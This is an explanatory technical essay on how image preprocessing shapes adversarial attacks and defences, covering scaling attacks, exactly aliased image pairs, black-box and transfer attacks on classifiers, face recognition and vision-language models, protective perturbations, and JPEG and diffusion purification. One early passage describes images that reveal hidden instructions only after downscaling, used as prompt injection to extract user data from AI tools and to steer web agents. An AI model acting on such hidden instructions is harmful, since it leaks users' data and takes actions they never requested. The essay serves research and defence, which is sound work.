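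Xiao and colleagues distinguish scaling attacks from adversarial examples because scaling attacks do not depend on the model. Quiring and colleagues add that these attacks would work even on a model that resisted every adversarial example. This is a sound distinction between methods of attack, but a poor reason to deny that the sheep picture is adversarial, since people who upload a sheep and get the answer "wolf" have received a wrong answer from the system. The model f is right about the scaled image t(x), while the whole system f∘t is wrong about the uploaded image x. Definitions that mention only "the model" do not specify whether they mean f or f∘t.

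When a picture of a sheep shrinks to a picture of a wolf, the repair has to be in the preprocessing, t. Engineers could retrain the model, f, to answer "sheep" for that small picture, but an unaltered photograph of a wolf can shrink to the same picture, and the retrained model would mislabel it. With an ordinary small perturbation, the processed picture still looks like the original to a person, and a better model could label it correctly. Showing the processed picture to a careful person is therefore a useful test of whether the preprocessing or the model failed.

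For a photograph, "what a careful person would say of the input" also depends on the viewing size. Lohn made one file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 pixels and a boat at 224. Xiao and colleagues made an image of a sheep that appeared as a wolf in several web browsers when a page displayed it at 224 pixels. They suggest that a fraudster could send two parties the same scanned contract and have it read differently on their screens. That contract would not be an adversarial example, because no machine-learning model makes an error, but the method is the same.

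More recent attacks hide words instead of animals. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when an AI system shrinks them. The security company used them to extract users' data from systems including Google's Gemini CLI. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions planted in material it was only meant to process. The system's mistake is to act on an instruction its user never saw or gave, even if the model reads the words correctly.

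One recent version of this attack depends on severe shrinking. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made pictures whose hidden text could not be recovered at 512 by 512 pixels but could be after heavy downsampling. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average against four commercial models. Success fell to 17.68% when the picture was shrunk only to 128 by 128 pixels, and to 5.60% at 336 by 336. In a separate test with web-browsing agents, the pictures changed the agent's actions only about 4% of the time.

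CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, if images are shrunk, showing users the version the model will receive. Showing that version keeps attackers from hiding content that appears only after shrinking, and removes the ambiguity about which picture the reference label describes.

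### Different pictures, identical inputs

Preprocessing also makes it possible to change what people see without changing what the model receives. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. In one pair, the first picture contains three marks and the second contains two, so the correct answer to "how many marks?" depends on the picture, even though the model receives the same input for both.

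The ordinary null space is not enough to find such a pair, because pixel values are whole numbers and a pattern from the null space usually contains fractions. Cakiroglu and colleagues rounded 72 such patterns, but none gave an exact match; about 1% of the resized values still differed. They therefore searched directly for whole-number patterns. This is possible because the resizing software they studied also stores its weights as whole numbers and divides only at the end.

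One of their patterns is short enough to check by hand. When software halves the width of a picture with a common smoothing filter, each new pixel is a weighted sum of four neighbouring old ones, with weights 1, 3, 3 and 1, divided by 8. The window then moves two pixels along. Line up the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) with one of these windows and add it to the picture. The new pixel changes by

(1×1 + 3×(−3) + 3×3 + 1×(−1)) / 8 = 0.

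The window to the left covers only the first two entries of the pattern, with weights 3 and 1, and 3×1 + 1×(−3) = 0. The window to the right covers only the last two, with weights 1 and 3, and 1×3 + 3×(−1) = 0, so preprocessing removes the pattern completely.

The pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 still vanishes when every entry is multiplied by 20, which changes the brightness by 20, −60, 60 and −20 levels. People can easily see changes that large, and repeating them along chosen rows produces a horizontal band. The pattern also vanishes under the bicubic filter, a slightly more elaborate filter that many models use. Cakiroglu and colleagues used the pattern to make pictures with two or three bands.

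Suppose a verifier, a model that judges whether a statement about a picture is correct, has to assess "there are two bands". The statement is true of the first picture and false of the second. The verifier receives the same numbers both times, so it accepts the statement with the same probability, p. Its chance of being right is p for the first picture and 1 − p for the second, and the average is

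½(p + 1 − p) = ½.

This holds for every verifier, including one that reasons for longer, looks again at the same input or takes a vote among many attempts. The theorem assumes that the two inputs match exactly and that the picture has no other route into the model, such as a second copy at higher resolution. If the inputs differ at all, some verifier could in principle tell them apart, even if every existing one fails. A measured score near one half is therefore only weak evidence of missing information, which an exact match would prove.

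Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed 45 pairs for three models. All 45 matched exactly, while none of 147 control attempts did. They also measured the models' internal scores for 18 pairs, and in every pair the two members had identical scores.

Whole-number patterns of this kind exist for every such resizing method, provided the picture is wide enough. Their entries can be too large to use, however, because a pixel value between 0 and 255 can change by at most 255. With the bicubic filter, halving a picture allows a pattern whose largest entry is 3, but shrinking it by a factor of 1.5 requires an entry above five billion, at least away from the picture's edges.

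The researchers used this limit to audit 20 configurations, each a released model's bicubic resizing at a stated input and output size. They could construct a pair in 17, all of which shrink the picture by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6). The other three shrink it by 1.5 or 2.5, and the construction is impossible there. This rules out only patterns that would vanish from any picture with room for them, and rounding may still make two particular pictures match. Four of the 20 configurations use sizes that differ from the model's normal settings, so the count does not describe 20 products as people use them.

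Exact matches of this kind should rarely occur by accident. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 200 benchmark pictures, and none had an original size that would shrink by a whole-number factor. After they resized all 200 to suit the method, 48 could carry the pattern at the strength used for the bands, and only eight showed the marks legibly. An attacker, however, can choose a suitable picture and size. The picture must also reach the resizing step intact, because JPEG compression beforehand can destroy the match.

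Area scaling stops the hidden-wolf attack because it averages every pixel, so a few pixels cannot control the small picture. It still loses some changes, because the small picture has too few numbers to hold all the information in the large one. For example, when area scaling shrinks a picture by a factor of 2, the pattern (1, −1) averages to zero and vanishes, just as (a, −a, b, −b) vanishes in system 1.

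### Lost information or an adversarial example

Suppose two pictures have different correct answers, one yes and one no, but preprocessing turns them into the same input. A model that can only answer yes or no, and always gives the same answer to the same input, must be wrong about exactly one of them. Which one depends on the model, and the person who makes the pair does not need to know. The pair as a whole is therefore not an adversarial example, but one of the pictures may be.

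Suppose the system classifies the two-band picture correctly, and someone adds the third band without changing the system's answer. Of the three formal definitions, only the error region counts the new picture as adversarial, as it did with the 3 redrawn as a 9 that the model still called a 3. A model that responded to the change could have classified the digit correctly, but here every possible model would fail as long as the resizing stays the same.

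Intent does not neatly separate lost information from an attack either. Cakiroglu and colleagues designed their pictures so that a verifier could not be right about both, which comes close to Goodfellow's requirement that someone intend the model to make a mistake. But their purpose was to measure which errors more reasoning could fix, and they describe the method as "repurposed from evasion to measurement". Someone with another purpose could use it to give a picture a visible mark that leaves no trace in the input a moderation system receives.

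The system errs on such a picture because the fact that decides the answer never reached the model. "Lost information" describes this cause, while "adversarial", in the error-based sense, means that the answer is wrong for the changed picture. Both terms can apply at once, and neither requires an attack.

A model can score above one half on these pairs only if it is given new information, but new information does not always help. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave a system a higher-resolution crop from the centre of each picture, its accuracy improved on 13 of 80 pairs, stayed the same on 60 and fell on 7.

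## When the attacker does not know the preprocessing

An attacker who hides a wolf in a picture of a sheep has to know how the software will shrink the picture. People attacking somebody else's product often don't know this, because companies rarely publish the details of their cropping, resizing and compression. Engineers choose these steps to make a system faster or more accurate, and the secrecy is usually not meant to keep attackers out. Several studies have measured how much protection it gives, with results ranging from under 2 to 78 percentage points.

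### Paying for pixels that do not count

Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the image classifier ResNet-18 using only the labels it returned. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they used up to 5,000 queries to look for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. Against the model alone, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of 3.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When they added an ordinary preprocessing step that shrank images from 1,024 pixels square to 224, the average rose to 28.5. They summarize such results by saying that the attacks become up to seven times less effective.

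Part of that rise came from the attack's settings. The average was 28.5 with the default settings and 16.5 with better ones. An attacker who knew how the system shrank its pictures needed only 3.7 again, so a well-tuned attack without that knowledge needed about 4.5 times as much.

The loss comes from how such attacks estimate a gradient. Near the point where the label changes, the attack makes many small random changes to the picture and records which of them flip the label. It then averages the changes, reversing those that did not flip it. In this experiment the resizing copied about one pixel in 21 and ignored the rest, so changes to the ignored pixels didn't affect the label. An attacker who doesn't know which pixels are ignored can't leave them out, so their random values stay in the average as noise and end up in the final perturbation. Rounding can also waste a query by removing all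 of its small changes.

Cropping allows a neat check of this explanation. Suppose a system keeps the central 224-pixel square of a 256-pixel picture, while an unaware attack spreads its changes evenly over the whole picture. For changes of equal strength, the L2 norm grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the perturbation is longer than it needs to be by a factor of

√(256² / 224²) = 256/224 ≈ 1.14.

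Geometry therefore predicts a penalty of 14%, and the attacks in the experiment paid between 8% and 16%.

The same calculation predicts a factor of 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6 for shrinking by copying single pixels, close to the measured 4.5. A norm of 3.7 spread over the 150,528 numbers in the small picture is a typical change of 2.4 brightness levels out of 255, and a norm of 16.5 spread over the 3.1 million numbers in the large picture is also about 2.4 levels. The unaware attacker's changes are therefore no stronger at any one pixel, but there are 21 times as many of them, and nearly all are useless. Every change counts toward an L2 budget, but the extra ones use up no more of an L∞ budget, which limits only the largest change.

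Extra queries do not make up for not knowing the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues gave another labels-only attack between 500 and 50,000 queries per image. Its results stopped improving after about 10,000, and across the whole range the version unaware of the preprocessing needed 4.5 to 4.8 times as much perturbation as the aware version.

### What knowledge restores

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can shrink the image first, search for an adversarial image at the smaller size, where every pixel reaches the model, and then compute the smallest change to the full-size image that shrinks to the same result. Rounding and compression require a different method, which favours changes that survive them. The table gives the average L2 norm of the change that a tuned attack needed with and without knowledge of the preprocessing.

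| Preprocessing | Attacker does not know it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 by copying single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 by averaging four pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round brightness to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Preprocessing can move a system's errors as well as hide them, and the right-hand column separates the two effects. When the resizing averages four pixels, an attacker who knows the preprocessing still needs a distance of 6.0, because all four pixels have to change. The nearest errors are therefore further from the original picture than they are for the model alone. The rest of the distance, from 6.0 to 25.5, is due to the attacker not knowing the preprocessing.

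JPEG compression instead moved errors closer to the original picture. An informed attacker needed a perturbation of only 1.5, less than half of what the model required without compression. A likely reason is that JPEG rounds coarsely at this quality, so a tiny change in the right place can push a value to the next rounding step and change the model's input by much more. Compression also made errors harder to find for an attacker who didn't know about it, so an engineer who tested the system only with such an attack would conclude that compression had made it safer.

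Sitawarin and colleagues argue that learning the preprocessing matters more than choosing a better attack. When the system shrank pictures by copying pixels, the weakest attack that used knowledge of the preprocessing needed a perturbation of 5.8, while the strongest attack without that knowledge needed 16.5. The advantage can be smaller when a system applies several preprocessing steps in a row. One test system shrank a picture to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded to whole brightness levels, much like the ResNet pipeline that PyTorch documents. An attack that aimed for a particular wrong label needed a perturbation of 122.4 without knowledge of these steps and 97.9 with it.

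Identifying the preprocessing took relatively few queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tested image models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for public use, where published settings let them check their answers. Seeing only labels, they identified a common resizing setting in about 49 queries on average, a crop in 52 and a JPEG quality in 70. When the model's input could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average was 632. An attacker does this once per system, while attacking each picture takes thousands of queries. The method tests candidates from a list, so it cannot identify a step that the attacker never thought of.

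### One file, two products

Commercial products prepare the same file differently. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and cut each processed picture into small square patches before analysing it. The researchers asked the models to count the cells of coloured grids and studied the pattern of their mistakes. They inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and used 16-pixel patches. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 seemed to keep pictures near their original size and use 14-pixel patches. The researchers could check the method against the published settings of the open Qwen models, but the figures for GPT-4o and Claude remain inferences. They estimate that a modest version of the test costs $10 to $50.

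They then used three surrogate models to design changes to 1,000 photographs, each with an assigned wrong category, under an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. An attempt succeeded if another OpenAI model judged that the product's description matched the wrong category and not the true one.

| How the researchers designed the pictures | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to either pipeline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
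| Tuned to GPT-4o's pipeline | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Tuned to Claude 3.7's pipeline | 62.5% | 18.5% |

At least 82% of the pictures tuned to GPT-4o made it name the assigned wrong category but did not make Claude do so, since 86.5 − 4.5 = 82. The reference label is the same for both products, because a person sees the same picture, so whether a picture succeeds as an attack depends on the product that receives it. Claude may still have described some of these pictures incorrectly, because the test counted only descriptions that matched the assigned category.

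The gap between 86.5% and 4.5% makes the table look like stronger evidence about preprocessing than it is. Most of that gap existed before any tuning, since the untuned attack already did 65 points better on GPT-4o than on Claude. The tuning also rewarded pictures that fooled the surrogates after GPT-4o's preprocessing and penalised those that fooled them after Claude's. Hu and colleagues do not separate these two effects, so the rise from 78.5% to 86.5% may understate what an attacker gains from knowing the pipeline when there is no second product to avoid fooling. In the reverse attempt, pictures tuned to fool Claude but not GPT-4o still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as Claude. Both products have since been superseded, and their successors may preprocess pictures differently.

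A file can work against one widely used product and fail against another, whether or not someone designed it to. If a company tests a suspicious picture on a rival's model, or on its own model through a different upload route, it still doesn't know what the picture does in the system its customers use.

### The same model behind different crops

GPT-4o and Claude differ in their models as well as their preprocessing. Face recognition allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can be used with different face detectors. A detector is a separate model that finds the face in a photograph so that the software can crop the photograph to it before comparing it with stored faces. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full knowledge of ArcFace, a leading recognition model, and varied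 only the preprocessing. They altered 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities so that each would no longer match another picture of the same person.

When the attacker and the system used the same detector, nearly every attempt succeeded. When they used different detectors, the success rate varied widely. Photographs designed with the Centerface detector succeeded every time when the system also used Centerface, but only 22% of the time when it used OpenCV's detector with the same recognition model. Photographs designed with the MTCNN detector still succeeded 99% of the time against a system that used RetinaFace, which produces similar crops.

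Similar crops explain only part of the pattern. When the attacker used Centerface, the overlap between the two detectors' crops accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened. The losses also differed by direction, and the same attack kept a 92% success rate going from OpenCV's detector to Centerface.

A face detector also differs from a fixed crop because the perturbation can change where it crops. Croft and colleagues ran the same detector again on the altered photographs and found that the crop had moved slightly, overlapping the original region by 93% to 94% on average. The attacks were not designed to move the crop, and the shift made them less effective. ArcFace scores similarity from −1 to 1, and a lower score is better for this attacker. The shift raised the score for one attack, LowKey, from −0.58 to −0.30. So even an attacker who knows which detector the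 system uses can design a perturbation for the wrong crop.

The researchers also varied the method of shrinking the face to ArcFace's input size and concluded that this made little difference. One exception in their results was MIM, an attack designed for shrinking that copies single pixels. When the system used any of three smoother methods, MIM left a similarity of 0.99, meaning that almost nothing remained of the perturbation. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since averaging dilutes the few pixels that such an attack alters. LowKey, whose design takes account of a blurred version of the picture, kept most of its strength.

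An attacker who does not know the preprocessing can design one perturbation against several possible pipelines. When Croft and colleagues did this with different detectors and resizing methods, LowKey's success against a system with OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%. But the attacker's candidates and the detectors used for testing all came from the same software library, DeepFace, so the result does not show how well the approach handles a detector from outside that library.

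### Why the effects differ so much

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found the smallest effect, in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They noticed that earlier studies of transfer often fed altered pictures straight into the target model, or only resized them, skipping the rest of its normal preprocessing. When they restored each model's default resizing and cropping, the targets' average accuracy under attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

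That difference of 1.6 points is much smaller than Croft's 78, but the attack rarely succeeded even without preprocessing. Li and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that every target classified correctly, so an accuracy of 86.16% means the attack worked on 13.84% of them. Preprocessing cut this to 12.21%, removing about one success in eight. In the face-recognition study, the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time before preprocessing, so their success rate could fall much further.

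The choice of measure can also make an attack's loss of strength look smaller or larger. When LowKey assumed MTCNN's crop but the system used a detector called Dlib, the similarity between the altered photograph and the original rose from −0.58 to 0.56. By that measure the attack lost most of its strength, but its success rate fell only from 100% to 96%, because the system with Dlib required a higher similarity to declare a match. Sitawarin's experiments used a third measure, the length of the perturbation an attack needs, and a factor of 4.5 in length does not correspond to any particular drop in success rate.

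The norm matters for the same reason. Sitawarin and colleagues used the L2 norm, which counts changes to pixels that the system discards. The face-recognition study, the experiments on GPT-4o and Claude, and the main results of Li and colleagues all used L∞ budgets, under which changing those pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Preprocessing therefore hurts an attacker with an L∞ budget only if it damages the useful part of the perturbation.

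How much preprocessing damages an adversarial perturbation depends on the step. Cropping a 256×256 image to 224×224 removes less than a quarter of the pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Shrinking a large image discards or averages most of its pixels, and a different face crop from the one the attacker assumed shifts and rescales the whole perturbation relative to the model's input.

Attacks also differ in how much variation their designers allow for. Li and colleagues' strongest general-purpose attack added noise, dropped parts of the perturbation, and shifted and resized the picture at random while searching. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it cut the other models' average accuracy to 35.7%, even though those models used their normal preprocessing and the attacker did not know what it was. An attack with less information can do far more damage than a naive one if its designers expect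 the picture to change before it reaches the model.

### Photographs that must survive an unknown resize

Before putting a portrait online, its owner can add a protective perturbation, a faint pattern meant to spoil any attempt to alter the picture with an AI editing tool. In threat-model terms, the owner is the attacker and the editing tool is the target. The owner has a harder task than most attackers. Someone attacking an image classifier can often try again after a failure, but the owner publishes the photograph once, and a stranger then chooses the tool that will process it.

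*Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies photographs with a median size of 11.3 megapixels. Editing tools first shrink such photographs to between about 0.25 and 4 megapixels. This divides the width of a 12-megapixel photograph by a factor of 1.7 to 7.1, and the photograph's owner does not know which. The researchers assumed that the owner did have the tool's encoder, which converts the photograph into the numbers the tool works with, because developers of open tools publish it.

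Shrinking an image weakens fine, noisy patterns because their ups and downs cancel when neighboring pixels are averaged. For example, shrinking the width and height by a factor of 4 averages blocks of 16 pixels, which reduces the amplitude of independent noise to about a quarter. Coarser patterns survive better, but the right coarseness for one shrink factor may be wrong for another.

To measure protection, Guo and colleagues gave an image editor the protected and unprotected versions of a photograph with the same instruction, such as "Make it snowy winter", and compared the two results with LPIPS. A score of zero would mean the protection had no effect on the edit. The table shows averages over 160 photographs for one editor, FLUX.2-klein, with a budget of 4 brightness levels. PhotoGuard is an established protection method, and SRIM is the researchers' own.

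| Protection | Width divided by 2 | Width divided by 4 | Width divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, designed at about one megapixel | 0.186 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| PhotoGuard, averaged over many sizes | 0.281 | 0.260 | 0.171 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.514 | 0.466 |

Designing for an average of many sizes helped, but left the smallest and largest sizes poorly protected. The owner cares about the worst case, because one successful edit is enough to produce a forgery. Guo and colleagues therefore made their method concentrate on whichever size was least protected at that point, and 48% of its steps went to the two ends of the range. The method took about three minutes per photograph.

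This is a partial remedy. On a subset of 40 photographs, compressing the shrunken picture as a JPEG of quality 75 cut SRIM's worst-case score from 0.398 to 0.150. At the same pixel budget, the protection also changed the photograph more than the established methods did, as measured by LPIPS at one megapixel. An owner who wants the picture to look untouched may have to use a smaller budget and accept less protection.

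A shared picture may go through other steps besides resizing by the editing tool. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective methods, notes that a sharing platform may re-encode a picture before any face recogniser processes it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which proposes a more durable protection, reports that JPEG compression on social media can remove up to 80% of the protective signal that earlier methods add. Sun (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, reports that pixel-level protections do not hold up well under several common transformations in a row.

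Tang and Bharati (2026) seem to contradict these findings in *PREEMPT*. They conclude that routine processing generally does not defeat existing protections. They found that compression and blurring had minor effects, while cropping followed by resizing had the largest. For PhotoGuard, the similarity between the protected picture and the original was 0.900 before processing, 0.895 after JPEG compression and 0.856 after cropping and resizing. Unprotected pictures scored 1.000, 0.988 and 0.940 in the same three conditions.

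These scores show that protected pictures still differ measurably from unprotected ones after processing. The researchers did not edit the processed pictures, so the scores do not show that an editing tool would fail on them. Guo and colleagues ran the test that matters to the owner by editing the pictures after shrinking them. Their results are better evidence that a photograph can resist editing at one size and lose most of its protection at another.

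## Preprocessing used as a defence

Shrinking and compressing a portrait can remove the protective pattern its owner added. A perturbation designed to fool an image classifier can be just as fragile, so a company that runs a classifier can compress, blur or redraw every picture before classifying it, hoping to remove the perturbation while keeping the object recognisable.

### Compressing the perturbation away

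JPEG compression is the classic example. It stores a picture's colour in less detail than its brightness, cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more heavily for fine patterns because people notice them less, which sets many faint ones to zero. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* that JPEG might also discard a perturbation too faint for people to see.

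One defence uses nine models, each made by retraining a network on images compressed at a different quality setting. Every model classifies the input at all nine settings, and the defence outputs the label with the most of the 81 votes. It was tested on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of German traffic signs against two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the gradient. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

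| Test pictures | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, unaltered | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, fast gradient sign method | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

DeepFool's perturbations were especially fragile. On CIFAR-10, the lightest compression, at quality 100, caused most of the drop in its success. A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the label changes, so a slight disturbance can change the label back.

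A year later, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) added randomness with *SHIELD*, which compressed each 8-by-8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80 so that an attacker could not predict the result. They reported that their approaches eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of grey-box attacks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The grey-box attacker knew every parameter of the classifier but did not know that the defence existed.

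### One input or every input

These figures show how often a defended system correctly classifies pictures that someone designed to fool an undefended one. An attack designed without regard to the defence is called non-adaptive, and its failure supports only the first of these two claims:

- This input no longer fools the system: f(t(x + δ₀)) = c(x) for one particular perturbation δ₀.
- No input within the budget fools the system: f(t(x + δ)) = c(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

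Preprocessing can correct the model's output on one adversarial input while another input within the same budget still causes an error. Suppose the correct answer is A for any number below 70, but a model outputs A only below 54 and B from there up. The input is 52 and the attacker can change it by at most 3. An attacker who considers only the model adds 2, and the model wrongly outputs B for 54. If the owner then starts rounding every input to the nearest ten, 54 becomes 50 and the model correctly outputs A. But if the attacker adds 3 instead, 55 rounds up to 60 and the model wrongly outputs B.

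*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested a ResNet-50 with JPEG compression applied to its inputs. The model classified 70.3% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. With a budget of 4 brightness levels, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker ignored the compression and 5.2% under the best attack that took it into account. With a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 60.8% and 0.2% respectively. Compression undid most of the attacks that ignored it, but for about 60% of the photographs, another perturbation within the same budget succeeded where the first had failed.

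*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked models that read a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the settings", and output the point on the screen to click. With full access to the model OS-Atlas and a budget of 16 brightness levels, the attack made the model click outside the correct element in 75.1% of attempts. Compressing the altered screenshots as JPEGs of quality 75 reduced the success rate to 19.6%, and a slight blur reduced it to 20.9%. For attacks aimed at one particular wrong element, the success rate fell from 44.9% to below 5%.

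Ran and Zhao had designed the perturbations without either step in mind. They state that the results apply only to this non-adaptive setting and do not establish robustness against an attack designed to get through the preprocessing. They also report that compression lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, so compression alone may have caused some of the remaining 19.6% of errors.

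A related experiment suggests that an attacker who adapts to the compression might recover some of the lost success. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG compression at the same quality cut the success of another attack, PRAC, from 93.3% to 21.6% on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Success rose again to 53.3% when PRAC's developers took the compression into account while searching for the perturbation. The model and task differ from those in *MissClick*, so this figure does not predict the result for OS-Atlas, but the drop from compression alone was similar.

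### Gradients that lead nowhere

Many defenders tried to attack their own systems with full knowledge of them and still reported strong results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that this was often because the defences, like defensive distillation, had made gradients useless without removing the errors.

Rounding can leave an attacker with no gradient to follow. In the example above, raising the input from 52 to 53 leaves the rounded value at 50, so the measured slope is zero. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. Random preprocessing makes the gradient change from one run to the next, and a long chain of computations can make it shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. They call all three problems obfuscated gradients.

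Backward pass differentiable approximation is a way to test a defence that contains a step with no useful gradient. It replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, but still uses the real step to produce every output. If the step barely changes a picture, the simplest approximation is to treat it as making no change, which gives it a gradient of 1. In the rounding example, an attacker using this method keeps raising the input, from 53 to 54 to 55, and checks each value with the real rounding. The answer changes at 55. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the search may take more steps.

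When preprocessing is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random runs to look for a perturbation that works across the whole range of transformations. This method is called expectation over transformation. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the wrong label's score by 3 under one random resizing and lowers it by 1 under another. Averaged over the two, brightening the pixel raises that score by 1, which helps the attacker.

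Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. The table shows four of the defences.

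| Defence | Accuracy under the defenders' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each brightness as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Transforming the image, by JPEG compression and other methods | Over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Resizing and padding at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained the model on adversarial examples, which changes f but not t. One of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a budget of about 8 brightness levels.

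The study concluded that any proposed defence needs an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation has to start again. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but even a careful adaptive evaluation can't confirm the claim when its attacks fail, because a better attack may exist.

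Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs: an attacker with more knowledge does worse than one with less, a larger budget does not produce more errors, or an attacker with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, even though they can replace the whole picture.

Räber and colleagues found a clear case of the first warning sign in Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images. With a budget of 4 brightness levels, an attacker who computed exact gradients through Hyperprior left accuracy at 78.8%, the same as with no attack. An attacker who ignored Hyperprior cut accuracy to 48.8%, and one who used another network to approximate its gradients cut it to 1.0%. Räber and colleagues also replaced the exact gradients with random numbers, and the attack did about as well as it had with the exact gradients, so those gradients had given the attacker no useful information.

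### Cost, secrecy and randomness

One argument defenders make for simple preprocessing is that it takes little compute and works with any model. JPEG software is widely available, and Das and colleagues point out that dedicated Intel hardware can compress images up to 24 times as fast as the standard machine-learning software they used. This is a good reason to use compression against careless attackers, as long as nobody assumes it will work equally well against more careful ones.

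Attacks also take computation, and some defenders have argued that attacking their system would take too much. The designers of the random resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to zero with an attack of that kind. They argue that a defence does not become more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right if the question is whether errors exist within the perturbation budget. A very large difference in computation could still matter to a company whose attackers have limited time and money, but better software can quickly remove that difference.

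A system's owner can also try to keep the preprocessing settings secret. The first JPEG study suggested that if an attacker learned which quality settings the system combined, the owner could choose others. But Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify a quality setting with relatively few queries, and an attacker may not even need to know it. Lin and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions about text in photographs, and compressed the altered photographs at quality 20. The model kept 66.9% accuracy against a set of attacks designed for qualities of 60 or higher. Adding an attack designed for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1%.

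Randomness did not protect the 2018 defence either. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) gave the attacker full knowledge of the models and the preprocessing. The attacker obtained a chosen wrong label in 64.3% of attempts, or 48.9% if the defender trained the models from scratch instead of adapting existing ones. These rates exclude pictures that received some other wrong label, so the defended system may have erred more often. The random compression probably still made the attack harder, but the defence stopped far fewer attacks than the 98% the defenders had reported.

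### Purification with learned models

Adversarial purification replaces fixed compression with a generative model trained on ordinary images. Its best-known form, used in DiffPure, adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images in small steps. Ideally, the classifier receives a clean image of the same object.

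An attacker who wants exact gradients must trace the calculation back through every denoising step. Storing those steps in full can take more memory than a graphics processor has, so many earlier evaluations used approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes a method that saves only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when needed. This roughly doubles the computing time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps.

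They used the method on DiffPure and on a purifier that repeatedly makes small changes to a picture so that it becomes more likely under an energy-based model.

| Purifier and test | Accuracy under approximate gradients | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, budget of 8 levels | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet with ResNet-50, budget of 4 levels | 40.9% | 22% |
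| Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10, budget of 8 levels | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The approximate figures for DiffPure come from its developers' own evaluation. The exact figures for ImageNet come from only 100 photographs, so the 22% could easily be off by eight points in either direction. The drops are still large and occurred in every test.

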